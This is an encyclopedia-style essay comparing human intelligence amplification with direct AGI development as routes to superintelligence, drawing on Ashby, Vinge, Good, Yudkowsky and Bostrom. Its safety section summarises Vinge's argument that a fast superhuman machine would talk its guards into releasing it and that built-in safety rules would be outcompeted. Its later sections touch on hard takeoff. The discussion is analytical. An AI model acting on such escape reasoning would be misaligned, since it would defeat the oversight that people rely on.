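# Intelligence amplification and direct AI development as routes to superintelligence

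## The two routes and what it means to arrive first

Superintelligence is a mind or system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. People who expect it to arrive describe two broad routes. Intelligence amplification raises people's problem-solving ability through outside tools or changes to the brain. The direct route is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, with no human mind inside it. Both ideas go back to the early decades of computing. In 1956 the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wrote that people could amplify intellectual power as they already amplified physical power, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would design still cleverer machines.

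Writers have disagreed about which route is faster, partly because they use the same words differently. The same forecast can be right or wrong depending on how the writer defines "human-level", "superintelligent" or "first".

### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ mostly in which people they compare AI with. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks as its standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult's and tests AI with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. An AI that reaches either standard probably won't be equal to people across all tasks. Current systems outdo people at many tasks and lag at others, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects from the start.

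Superintelligence is a much higher standard. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues ask for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. An amplified scientist could surpass every other living scientist and still fall far short of both standards.

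The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so a standard defined by human performance rises whenever the tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Chalmers likewise fixes the baseline at current human standards. Any discussion of amplification needs a fixed baseline, because if amplified people count as the new human standard, nobody can ever amplify people beyond it.

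The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or is better organised. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, as people can do work that other animals cannot. A reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, illustrates the difference between speed and collective superintelligence with the job of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually create the others, so the distinction matters most at the beginning. It matters for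 comparing routes because different routes tend towards different forms. Better institutions would yield a collective gain, and genetic changes to the brain would, if they worked, yield mainly a gain in quality.

### Self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. For example, a student who finds a better way to memorise vocabulary has become better at improving, not just learned more words. According to the encyclopedia entry *recursive self improvement*, ordinary self-improvement gives a steady succession of gains, whereas improving the ability to improve makes each step larger than the last. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in intelligence that would result. "Singularity" is a looser word, best kept for the hypothetical end state. *Self-Reference in Large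 Language Models* (2026) uses it this way, treating the explosion as the process leading there and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism.

A seed AI is an AI designed to understand and improve its own design, starting out less capable than it is meant to become. In a mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had invented the term, which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His correspondent asked what it would mean for a program to "understand" anything.

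Recursive self-improvement covers more than one program editing itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also counts an AI that builds an entirely new system, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a loop that runs through human researchers, AI agents, automated tests and computing hardware together. The improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next, and AI doing a growing share of the research does not by itself show that they do. Under this broader definition, intelligence amplification could in principle also be recursive, with smarter people finding better ways to make people smarter.

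### What each method of amplification changes

Methods of intelligence amplification share little except their aim. Sorting them by what they alter also sorts them by how soon they could produce gains.

| What changes | Examples | When the gain arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tools | Writing, search engines, proof-checking software, better-organised research groups | As soon as people learn to use them |
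| The genome a person starts life with | Embryo selection, gene editing before birth | After the child grows up |
| The living brain | Drugs, electrodes, transplanted neurons, gene editing in adult brain cells | Within the life of the person treated |
| The material the mind runs on | Brain emulation | When the emulation runs |

A polygenic score is a number that predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Embryo selection means using polygenic scores to choose which IVF embryo to implant. Gene editing in an adult fits in two rows of the table because it changes the DNA of a brain that has already developed.

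*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt), is the most wide-ranging survey of these methods. It sorts them differently, by how much people have to understand about what improves thinking. Genetic methods copy what nature has already done, so researchers need to know which variants go with high ability, but not how those variants build a better brain. Tools for thought and brain emulation require people to work out for themselves what would make thinking better. Benson-Tilsen openly favours genetic engineering, dismisses cognitive drugs and brain training as too weak to matter, and warns that the numbers in the summary table are made up.

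Brain emulation, also called uploading, means running a detailed computer model of a particular scanned brain, and it fits badly under either route. An emulation of a mathematician would think as she did, so tsvibt lists emulation as a way of amplifying humans. It would also be a program that its owners could copy and speed up. Bostrom, in an article for The Conversation, counts emulation among the paths to machine intelligence, and Chalmers uses it to argue that human-level AI is possible. It is not the direct route as defined above, because the program is a model of a human mind. But the scan alone does not make anyone more intelligent either. Chalmers points out that beyond a certain point, a more faithful emulation of the same brain is no more intelligent. Any gain has to come from faster hardware, many copies or changes to the emulated brain.

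Human-machine teams, in which a person and a computer system work on one task and are judged by their joint result, are similarly hard to classify. For example, a mathematician might choose a conjecture, have an AI system search for a proof, then check and repair the result. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen (2017) write in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* that amplification typically puts people and machines to work together, while AI research aims to hand the whole task to the machine. By that distinction, the mathematician's case is amplification. Chalmers instead stipulates that brain implants and minds extended by technology count as artificial, so a capable enough team of this kind would count as greater-than-human AI.

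One way to tell amplification from the direct route is to remove the person and see how much worse the result becomes. Genewein and colleagues considered a similar definition of superintelligence, under which a system qualifies once adding a large group of humans makes almost no difference to its performance. They set it aside, partly because it might put the bar much higher, and partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards things they find worthwhile. The test is still useful for classifying the mathematician's case. If her checking and repairing matter less each year, the team gradually moves from amplification to the direct route, with no specific date when it switches.

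### The IQ scale and where it stops

Proposals to change the brain usually state their expected gains in IQ points or in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) is a measure of spread. Makers of IQ tests set the average score at 100 and one SD at 15 points, so that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve all the way up, rarity increases very steeply:

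| Distance above average | IQ | Share of people above this level | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 115 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| +3 SD | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| +5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| +7 SD | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

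The bottom row is tsvibt's target for "strong" amplification, which is many people at a level that chance would be unlikely to produce in even one person.

Only the upper part of this table rests on measurement. Most IQ tests go no higher than 160, and their margins of error widen well before that because test makers have so few people at the top to calibrate against. Even ordinary high scores are somewhat unreliable. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following California schoolchildren who had scored above 140, and on a later retest their scores had dropped by nine points on average. Some drop was expected, because the highest scorers on an imperfect test include some who were lucky that day. Terman's study also tested and rejected two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who later won Nobel Prizes in physics.

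An IQ score ranks a person against others of the same age. A score of 145 means that someone did better than all but about 1 in 740 of them. It does not measure an amount of intelligence the way kilograms measure mass, and the step from 145 to 160 may not be the same difference in ability as the step from 100 to 115. For a mind that outranks everyone, scores of 250 and 600 would carry the same information. A prediction that some genetic method will produce people with an IQ of 205 is therefore an extrapolation from a statistical model, and no existing test could confirm it.

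The scale fails for machines even within the human range. One number can summarize many of a person's abilities because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers notes that those correlations need not hold in artificial systems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* concludes that an excellent result on an IQ test is no reason to credit an AI with broad ability beyond such tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a related argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, which enough training data can produce without any general reasoning ability.

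There are substitutes, but none offers a practical way to compare a gene-edited child with a language model. The Legg-Hutter score defines intelligence as average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues use it to make sense of a continuum from people to far more capable systems, but say they do not apply it literally. Chalmers shows that one can also consider a specific ability, such as programming, instead of general intelligence, provided that having more of that ability helps in building systems that have even more of it.

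### Three questions about which comes first

One question is which route will first produce anything that outperforms the best living person across most intellectual fields. The question specifies "most fields" because machines already outperform people in single ones. Genewein and colleagues give the examples of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and they count neither as a superintelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was answering this question in 1993, when he named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence and expected it between 2005 and 2030. Anyone who hopes to create people at +7 SD is, in effect, answering it too. This is a fairly low bar for amplification, since one sufficiently gifted person would clear it without being a superintelligence.

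Which route will first start a runaway process is a separate question. Good and Yudkowsky both wrote about a runaway process started by machines. Chalmers allows that enhanced brains might begin an intelligence explosion by discovering further enhancements. But he suspects that any enhancement that keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage", because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may impose other limits. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field divided over whether a runaway process is possible and when it might happen.

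These two answers can differ. Someone may believe that gene-edited people will be the first to outthink everyone now alive, but that only machines can sustain runaway growth. A critic who replies to the first claim by citing the speed of computers has not addressed it.

Bostrom's view of which route should come first does not follow from his forecasts. In his article for The Conversation, he says that nobody knows which path will reach human-level machine intelligence first, and that the ultimate limits of machines lie far above those of any enhanced brain. He still thinks that perhaps the most attractive path is to enhance people's biological cognition before building superintelligent machines. He expects this to bring the machines sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, but he accepts that in return for having more competent people oversee the transition.

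tsvibt reaches the same preference from a darker premise, that people now alive cannot work out how to build AGI safely and that much more capable people might. A later essay, tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, takes up the possibility that amplification could instead increase the danger from AGI. Its author expects the effect to be protective, but published the reasoning partly to invite counterarguments.

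## The case that amplifying people is easier

People who think amplification is easier usually argue that human brains already work. Someone improving a brain starts with a mind that can reason, learn and talk, whereas someone building AGI has to produce all of that first. Vinge gave the best-known statement of this argument in 1993. In 1956 Ashby had made the more basic claim that people can amplify intelligence at all, but his argument supports building intelligent machines at least as well as it supports amplifying people.

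### Ashby's argument from selection

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, wanted a way to solve social and economic problems too hard for anyone alive. He considered searching for a genius, but IQ tests had found few people above 150 and nobody above 200. He thought breeding cleverer people was no more promising. He wrote that the Romans may have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but people gained real physical power only when James Watt's steam engine let them draw on nature's. A modern workman controls a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supply about a tenth of one. Ashby noted that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That number has no literal meaning, but the comparison shows that he had in mind a machine outside the user's head.

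Ashby first argues that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones, and that producing the possibilities takes no intelligence. He calculated that if someone read the collisions of air molecules as a binary code, a cubic centimetre of air would spell out a given 13-symbol equation more than 100,000 times a second. It would also spell out vast numbers of false equations, and a mathematician's contribution is to reject them.

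The second step is that people can amplify selection, which is measured in bits. Choosing one of N equally likely options is a selection of log₂ N bits, so choosing between two is a selection of one bit. Ashby imagines that he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. That choice leads his secretary to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection.

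If intellectual power is the power to select well, then people can amplify it too. In a textbook he published the same year, Ashby wrote only that the two may be equivalent.

Ashby argued that a machine can amplify a person's power to select, just as an engine amplifies physical power. An obvious objection is that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. Ashby replied that a medieval engineer could have argued in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a man's power. A stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. His muscles only move the coal, and the burning coal drives the wheels. Likewise, a gardener who chooses a sieve can let it separate the stones from the soil instead of picking out each one.

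Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the homeostat. It had four boxes of components that continually disturbed one another, and four needles that were supposed to rest at the centre. Whenever the needles failed to settle there, the machine changed its internal conditions, working through some 300,000 random combinations until one held the needles steady. Ashby had supplied the combinations without knowing which would work.

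The additional selection still has to come from somewhere. In the textbook, Ashby compared his amplifier to a crane, whose driver draws on a supply of fuel rather than magnifying his own strength. Measured in bits, the total selection can't exceed the sum of the separate selections that went into it. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, he stated the limit for both brains and computers. Even a genius's brain can't select better than chance without using information that it has received and processed, and the same is true of a computer.

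### Who chooses the goal

Suppose a chemist wants the best drug molecule out of a million candidates. Picking one from a million is a selection of about 20 bits. If a machine cuts the million down to a thousand, it selects 10 bits, and the chemist who then picks one from the thousand selects the other 10. Together they have selected twice as much as she did herself. The factor grows as the machine cuts further:

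| Candidates the machine leaves | Machine's share (bits) | Person's share (bits) | Total divided by person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 19.9 | 0 | No limit |

By this measure, amplification is greatest when the person has almost nothing left to do. In the last row, the result would be the same if she left the room after stating what she wants, so that case is effectively direct AI development.

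She still has to state the machine's screening test, which the table leaves out. If she chose it from eight possible tests, she supplied another three bits. The communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff, describing Ashby's amplifier, finds human intelligence in exactly two places, the choice of a criterion from outside the machine and the machine's construction. Ashby's own example of a criterion was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A machine that searched for such a society might find one that kept crime down by locking up half the population, because the criterion did not rule this out. Ashby saw that the size of the human selection depends on which other conditions people could have named, but he did not discuss what happens when they forget an important one.

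Ashby was more worried that the search would never finish. A problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings, has 100^1000 combinations, and testing one combination per second would take about 10^1993 years. A faster machine would hardly help. But if the machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests and finishes in a little over a day. Ashby thought that social and economic problems can often be split up and solved this way, though he admitted that nobody had properly explored the question. He had therefore shown that an amplifier was possible in principle and given some reasons to hope it would be practical.

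Readers took Ashby's argument as support for both amplifying people and building intelligent machines. Time's *Science* section reported that machines might amplify human intelligence as a bulldozer's engine amplifies its driver's muscles. Ashby himself concludes that people can build a system more intelligent than its designer, and an editor who introduced a later reprint treated his method as standard practice in AI. Both readings are fair. Ashby gives a good reason to think that people can solve problems beyond their own abilities by building the right devices, but no reason to think that they will remain an important part of the combination, except as the source of its goals.

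### Vinge's "much easier road"

In the 1960s the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart turned the general idea of amplification into proposals for computers that people would think with. By 1993 many people had one on their desk. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, named four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

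- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users
- interfaces so close that a person using one counts as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human intellect

Vinge mainly used "intelligence amplification" to mean networks and interfaces. He thought this work was more mundane than AI, and pointed out that most of the people developing it didn't recognise it as intelligence amplification. In his view, every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on was already, in some sense, an increase in intelligence. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

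Vinge then claimed that amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in people, so improving people ought to be easier than working out what they really are and then building machines that are all of that. He also offered some support from biology, including the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an addition to a more primitive, crystal-based form of life. He called this precedent conjectural, and it adds little to his argument.

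The argument holds only if AI researchers must understand intelligence before they can build it. That was a natural assumption in 1993, but modern AI developed differently. Developers train a neural network on large amounts of data until it performs well, and according to an essay in Nautilus, the resulting structures remain mysterious to them. Evolution also produced intelligence without anyone understanding how it works.

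Amplification, however, can require a great deal of understanding, as Vinge's own figures for brain interfaces illustrate. He thought a direct link at 100 bits per second might be feasible without precise targeting, because the brain could learn to use whatever connection it got. Even that speed would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a new channel to the brain, rather than taking over an existing one, would be far harder still. The ten-thousandfold increase in speed therefore depends on finding out how people work, which Vinge hoped amplification would avoid.

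Vinge compared how hard each route is to design. The futurist Michael Anissimov, in an interview with Gizmodo (2016), compared how hard each is to research and reached the opposite conclusion. AI researchers can try out ideas on paper and in code, but developing powerful brain implants requires deep neurosurgery on people, most of which would be illegal, and a failed experiment could cause seizures, insanity or death. Anissimov also thought that evolution had tuned the brain so finely that most attempts to enhance it would break it. If so, starting from a finished design is partly a handicap, a problem that Yudkowsky illustrated by comparing birds with aircraft.

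These objections apply mostly to implants. They are weaker against ordinary tools and genetic methods, which need neither brain surgery nor a detailed map of the brain. Vinge was right that tools are the easy part, but he didn't show, as his case required, that improving them would by itself give people superhuman intelligence.

### The research list, thirty-three years later

Vinge said he was not proposing that AI research be "ignored or less funded", since advances in AI would often help intelligence amplification, and vice versa. (The version in the *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (1993), leaves out the words about funding.) He wanted people to see that network and interface research was as profound as AI, and suggested projects that would look more important from that point of view.

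| Vinge's proposal | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let people use their intuition to guide programs through problems such as hill climbing, where a program improves a solution step by step | Developers train neural networks with a relative of hill climbing that runs without a person guiding the steps |
| Merge artists' taste with computer graphics | Artists use AI tools, and anyone can get a finished picture from a written request |
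| Let human-machine teams into chess tournaments | Garry Kasparov promoted separate matches for computer-assisted players |
| Free computer users from the desk | Billions of people carry smartphones |
| Build decision-support programs that take guidance as well as give it | Users correct and redirect chatbots in ordinary language |
| Use local networks to make teams more effective than their members | Shared documents and group chat are routine in offices |
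| Treat the internet as a combined human and machine tool | Billions of people use it daily, and AI developers trained language models on its text |
| Connect computers directly to nerves and brains | Some paralysed people have communicated through implants in trials |

He also suggested giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were forming. He didn't expect early success, but he imagined that this might eventually produce animals with new intellectual abilities. Nobody has yet produced such animals.

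Most of Vinge's list holds up well as a prediction of what people would build. Phones and the internet let people find out and do more in an hour, and in that sense made them more capable. The list is much weaker evidence that amplification is the easier route, because the two entries that mattered most ended up speeding direct AI development. Vinge wanted people inside the hill-climbing process, but the great advances came from a process that could make billions of small adjustments without them. He thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". The internet may have brought superhuman intelligence closer mainly by giving AI developers an enormous collection of human writing. Vinge had expected work on amplification to help AI, but apparently not this much.

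### His doubts about safety

Vinge hoped that amplification would be safer because he didn't think people could keep a superhuman machine under control. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his guards would talk them into letting him out. He also thought that rules built into the machine's mind would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favour the unrestricted machines. If people themselves became the superhuman minds, they would at least take part in what followed.

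After reviewing his own proposals, he was no longer confident. He wrote that they deserved consideration and might give people more options, but that some were "a little scarey on their face". One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". The first people to become far more intelligent than everyone else would have an advantage that nobody else could easily challenge. They would also have a human nature that evolved over millions of years in which losing a competition could be deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be kinder.

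Anissimov made the same case more strongly, arguing that enhanced people could keep an ordinary human morality and use their intellects for selfish or even genocidal ends, whereas programmers could give an AGI stable, benevolent motives from the start. His comparison assumes that programmers write the motives in and that they succeed. Developers now train AI models first on human text and then on examples and feedback, and cannot simply inspect the motives that result. Vinge was more cautious, saying only that a newly built mind "might possibly" be more benign. But today's AI models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about rivalry and deception, so they aren't minds built from nothing in his sense either.

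The point about a sinister elite doesn't depend on any of this. It would apply equally to a genetic treatment that only the rich could buy and an implant that only one army had. It applies much less to tools that spread quickly and cheaply. Vinge worried more about amplifying individuals than about the internet, though he acknowledged that some people saw even an awakened internet as a nightmare.

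### The forecast

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because a friend had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising it within the next thirty. Good, whom Vinge quoted, had thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the twentieth century ended.

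The date rested mostly on trends in computer hardware. Vinge reported that most participants in a 1992 workshop expected machines to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the largest computers could be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power. Vinge thought that if the minority was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the transition might never happen.

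As of December 2026, Vinge's forecast has four years left to run. Superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005, so the first half was right. The essay's abstract makes a stricter prediction, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Nobody had created it by then, but having the means is a weaker condition and harder to check. AI systems now surpass the best people in a growing number of fields, and 2030 looks like a much more reasonable guess than it did for most of the years since Vinge made it.

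Even if the forecast comes true, it won't show that he was right that amplifying people is easier, because its dates covered all four routes together and the systems now closest to fulfilling it are AI models. No implant or genetic treatment has produced a person who outthinks everyone else. An experienced researcher with an AI model can do far more than one without, but much of the difference comes from the model.

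### What Vinge said later

Vinge returned to the essay several times, and his emphasis gradually moved away from amplification. In notes added in 2003 and printed in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he still found the dates reasonable, but he thought he had missed the best argument against the whole idea, which was that people might have powerful enough hardware and never manage to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-seriously proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's, so that every doubling of computing power would add the same small improvement. He named two trends to watch: progress with large software projects, and progress in applying ideas from biology to massively parallel systems. Neural networks belong to the second trend, and they got around the difficulty he described because nobody had to write out their behaviour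 line by line.

The notes also distinguish a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or more and leaves time for planning, from a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours. In a 2008 essay quoted by Gizmodo, Vinge gave the speed at which malicious software spreads as one reason to think a hard takeoff was possible. In the original case for amplification, change had seemed gradual, with tools getting better and people adapting to them.

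In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge described the transition as far from certain but still the most likely future that avoided catastrophe. In *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk to an AI conference, he kept the 2005–2030 window but changed his list of routes. He replaced the separate entry for biology with a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, and remarked that biological life "doesn't have legs" for this purpose. He was still hopeful about people working with networks, but he observed that there were only a few billion people, however good the networks became, and that the machine side had "a lot more headroom".

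The 2010 notes also make milder claims about safety. They say that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it happened suddenly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded", but that it could also happen gradually. The notes favor a picture, credited to the writer David Brin, in which computers supply extra processing power and the human part supplies desires and goals. Ashby's argument had left people a similar role in 1956. This picture explains how people could still matter in a combined system, but it doesn't make amplification the easier route, since the computers would do most of the thinking.

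### Later defenders

Other writers repeated Vinge's reason, generally without adding to it. The World Economic Forum's *What is intelligence amplification?* (2015) says the great advantage of amplification is still that it builds on millions of years of evolution, while AI starts from scratch. The futurist Jamais Cascio, in an article for *The Atlantic* discussed by the Foresight Institute, argued that people have always made themselves smarter with technology, from writing to Google, and suspected that a stand-alone AI would remain a narrow tool. The World Economic Forum's *Forget AI. The real revolution could be IA* (2017) relied on AI's failure to beat people at complex problem solving or at tasks that need a feel for nuances in language. That was a fair description of AI in 2017, but it is badly out of date.

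Some of the people who most want amplification today, such as tsvibt and Bostrom, favour it for safety reasons and don't claim that it is easier. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports amplification but says it could not keep up with unrestrained AI progress. It compares amplified people to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race a Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the racing car first.

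## The case that artificial intelligence arrives first

People who expect AI to arrive first usually argue that engineers can build, test and copy a machine much faster than anyone can safely change a brain. Good argued in the 1960s that sufficiently clever machines would leave people far behind, and Yudkowsky compared the two routes in 2006. Both expected AI to require a much better understanding of thinking than has proved necessary.

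### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then reasoned as follows:

- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than any person.
- It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again.
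- There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that fits Good's definition would do it better than any one person. But teams design modern computer chips and AI models. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still achieve less than a company with thousands of engineers, at least until somebody had enough computers to run thousands of copies of it.

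Good also assumed that each improvement would lead to another of similar size. If every machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as good as the first machine. If instead each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Good gave no reason to expect the first pattern rather than the second.

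Good (1962) had already described how people might build the first machine. He observed that our ancestors spent only a million of their many years of evolution in human form, and inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who managed that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

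If Good was right that the main difficulty is reaching the intelligence of an ordinary person, a machine that does so will soon surpass a genius. Yudkowsky similarly argued later that the gap between a fool and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between an amoeba and a human. Amplification starts at the human level, which seems a large advantage, but an AI developer who reaches that level has no particular reason to slow down there.

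I. J. Good thought that designers of an ultraintelligent machine would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fairly describes the networks behind today's AI models.

His argument doesn't show that machines will come before amplified people, because it starts from a machine that somebody has already built. A sufficiently amplified person might start a similar process. To show that AI comes first, someone had to compare how hard each process is to start.

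### Yudkowsky on improving people

Yudkowsky (2008) compared the two routes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The chapter appeared in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes, but the draft dates from August 2006, several years before deep learning took over AI research. Yudkowsky imagined someone who is nervous about AI and would rather scan people into computers, neuron by neuron, and slowly upgrade them until they are superintelligent. He asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid becoming attached to an option that doesn't exist.

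A brain emulation project would also need a computer that could run the scan. The emulation would have to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information, which Yudkowsky argued takes far more computing power than the brain has. He thought the scanner would probably depend on advanced molecular nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains combined. He conceded in a footnote that better electron microscopes might be enough for the scan.

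The project would also produce a great deal of brain science. For years before anyone could run a complete scan, researchers would have extremely detailed pictures of neural circuits at work and would presumably try to understand them. AI developers could use whatever these researchers learned.

A faithful brain emulation is no more intelligent than the person it copies, so somebody would have to upgrade it. According to Yudkowsky, upgrading it would take an excellent understanding of the brain's high-level functions and of how they contribute to intelligence. Anyone who had this understanding could probably build an AI with it.

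The brain's parts evolved to work together within narrow limits, not to be modified by people. A change in the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can trigger schizophrenia and other disorders, so an upgraded mind might be more intelligent but not sane. Yudkowsky therefore found it implausible that anyone would scan a human being and upgrade them without harming their sanity before someone built an AI.

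Yudkowsky compared developing AI directly to building a Boeing 747 from scratch, and amplifying human intelligence to enlarging a living bird until it is as big and as fast as a 747. Building the aircraft isn't easy, but the bird has to survive every stage of the work. Enlarging the bird also requires learning aerodynamics, in order to know which changes will keep it in the air. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build the 747 and then have it upgrade the bird.

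The comparison fits attempts to turn a brain into something far beyond human, but it fits modest improvements less well. Poultry breeders produced much larger turkeys without any theory of how to build one, although the heaviest breeds can no longer fly.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had chosen an extreme case, and he objected to milder enhancements for a different reason. Caffeine may make some people sharper, but it doesn't make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein. Raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is also a different task from raising a Nobel Prize winner beyond the human range. He suggested that if a treatment can't produce minds better than the best existing ones, it might be better to find an extremely smart person and have them work on the problem. This overlooks the value of numbers. A treatment that produced a million people as able as today's best few thousand could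 matter a great deal, even if none of them surpassed the best existing minds.

He also expected biological enhancement to be slow for more ordinary reasons. Regulators might refuse to approve experiments on people, and researchers would have to work around poor designs produced by natural selection. An enhanced person would also still have to learn a field, which takes even a genius years.

At the end of his discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "assign strong confidence" to the claim that Friendly AI, his name for AI with reliably benevolent goals, is easier or safer than human augmentation. He said he might change jobs if somebody found a way to augment people that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter. He was unsure whether people could build *safe* AI before they could enhance themselves, but he still thought it exceedingly unlikely that the first superhuman intelligence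 people met would be an upgraded upload.

He based his advice on the consequences of being wrong. Working on AI safety in the meantime does no harm if AI turns out to be far harder than enhancement, but leaving that work to enhanced successors may be a fatal mistake if AI turns out to be easier. He has since named human enhancement as a main way to avoid extinction by AGI, as tsvibt reports, but only assuming that somebody delays AGI first.

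### How his premises have held up

Whether an emulation needs more computing power than an AI depends on how much biological detail it has to copy. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave rough costs for simulating a single neuron in real time. Multiplied by about 100 billion neurons, they give these figures for a whole human brain:

| Model of each neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | For a whole brain |
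|---|---|---|
| Extremely simple | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Realistic, with each neuron divided into many compartments | 1 billion to 10 billion | 10^20 to 10^21 |

The most powerful supercomputer in 2013 could perform about 3 × 10^16 operations per second, and the largest now exceed 10^18. Existing hardware can therefore run the two simpler models but not the most detailed one. AI designers can leave out any detail that doesn't help, so in principle an AI never needs more computing power than an emulation of equal ability.

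But Yudkowsky compared only the computation needed to run the finished minds. Developers have to train an AI model before it can do anything useful, and training takes far more computation than a single use of the model. An emulation would start with everything the scanned person knew. But nobody has yet scanned a whole human brain in the necessary detail, which is a bigger obstacle to emulation than a shortage of computers.

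The weakest premise is that an upgrade requires a theory of intelligence. An upgrade that changes how a mind works does require one, but the owner of an emulation could also copy it or move it to faster hardware. Bostrom estimated that an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Embryo selection can also be done without a theory, because it requires only data on which genetic variants are associated with high ability.

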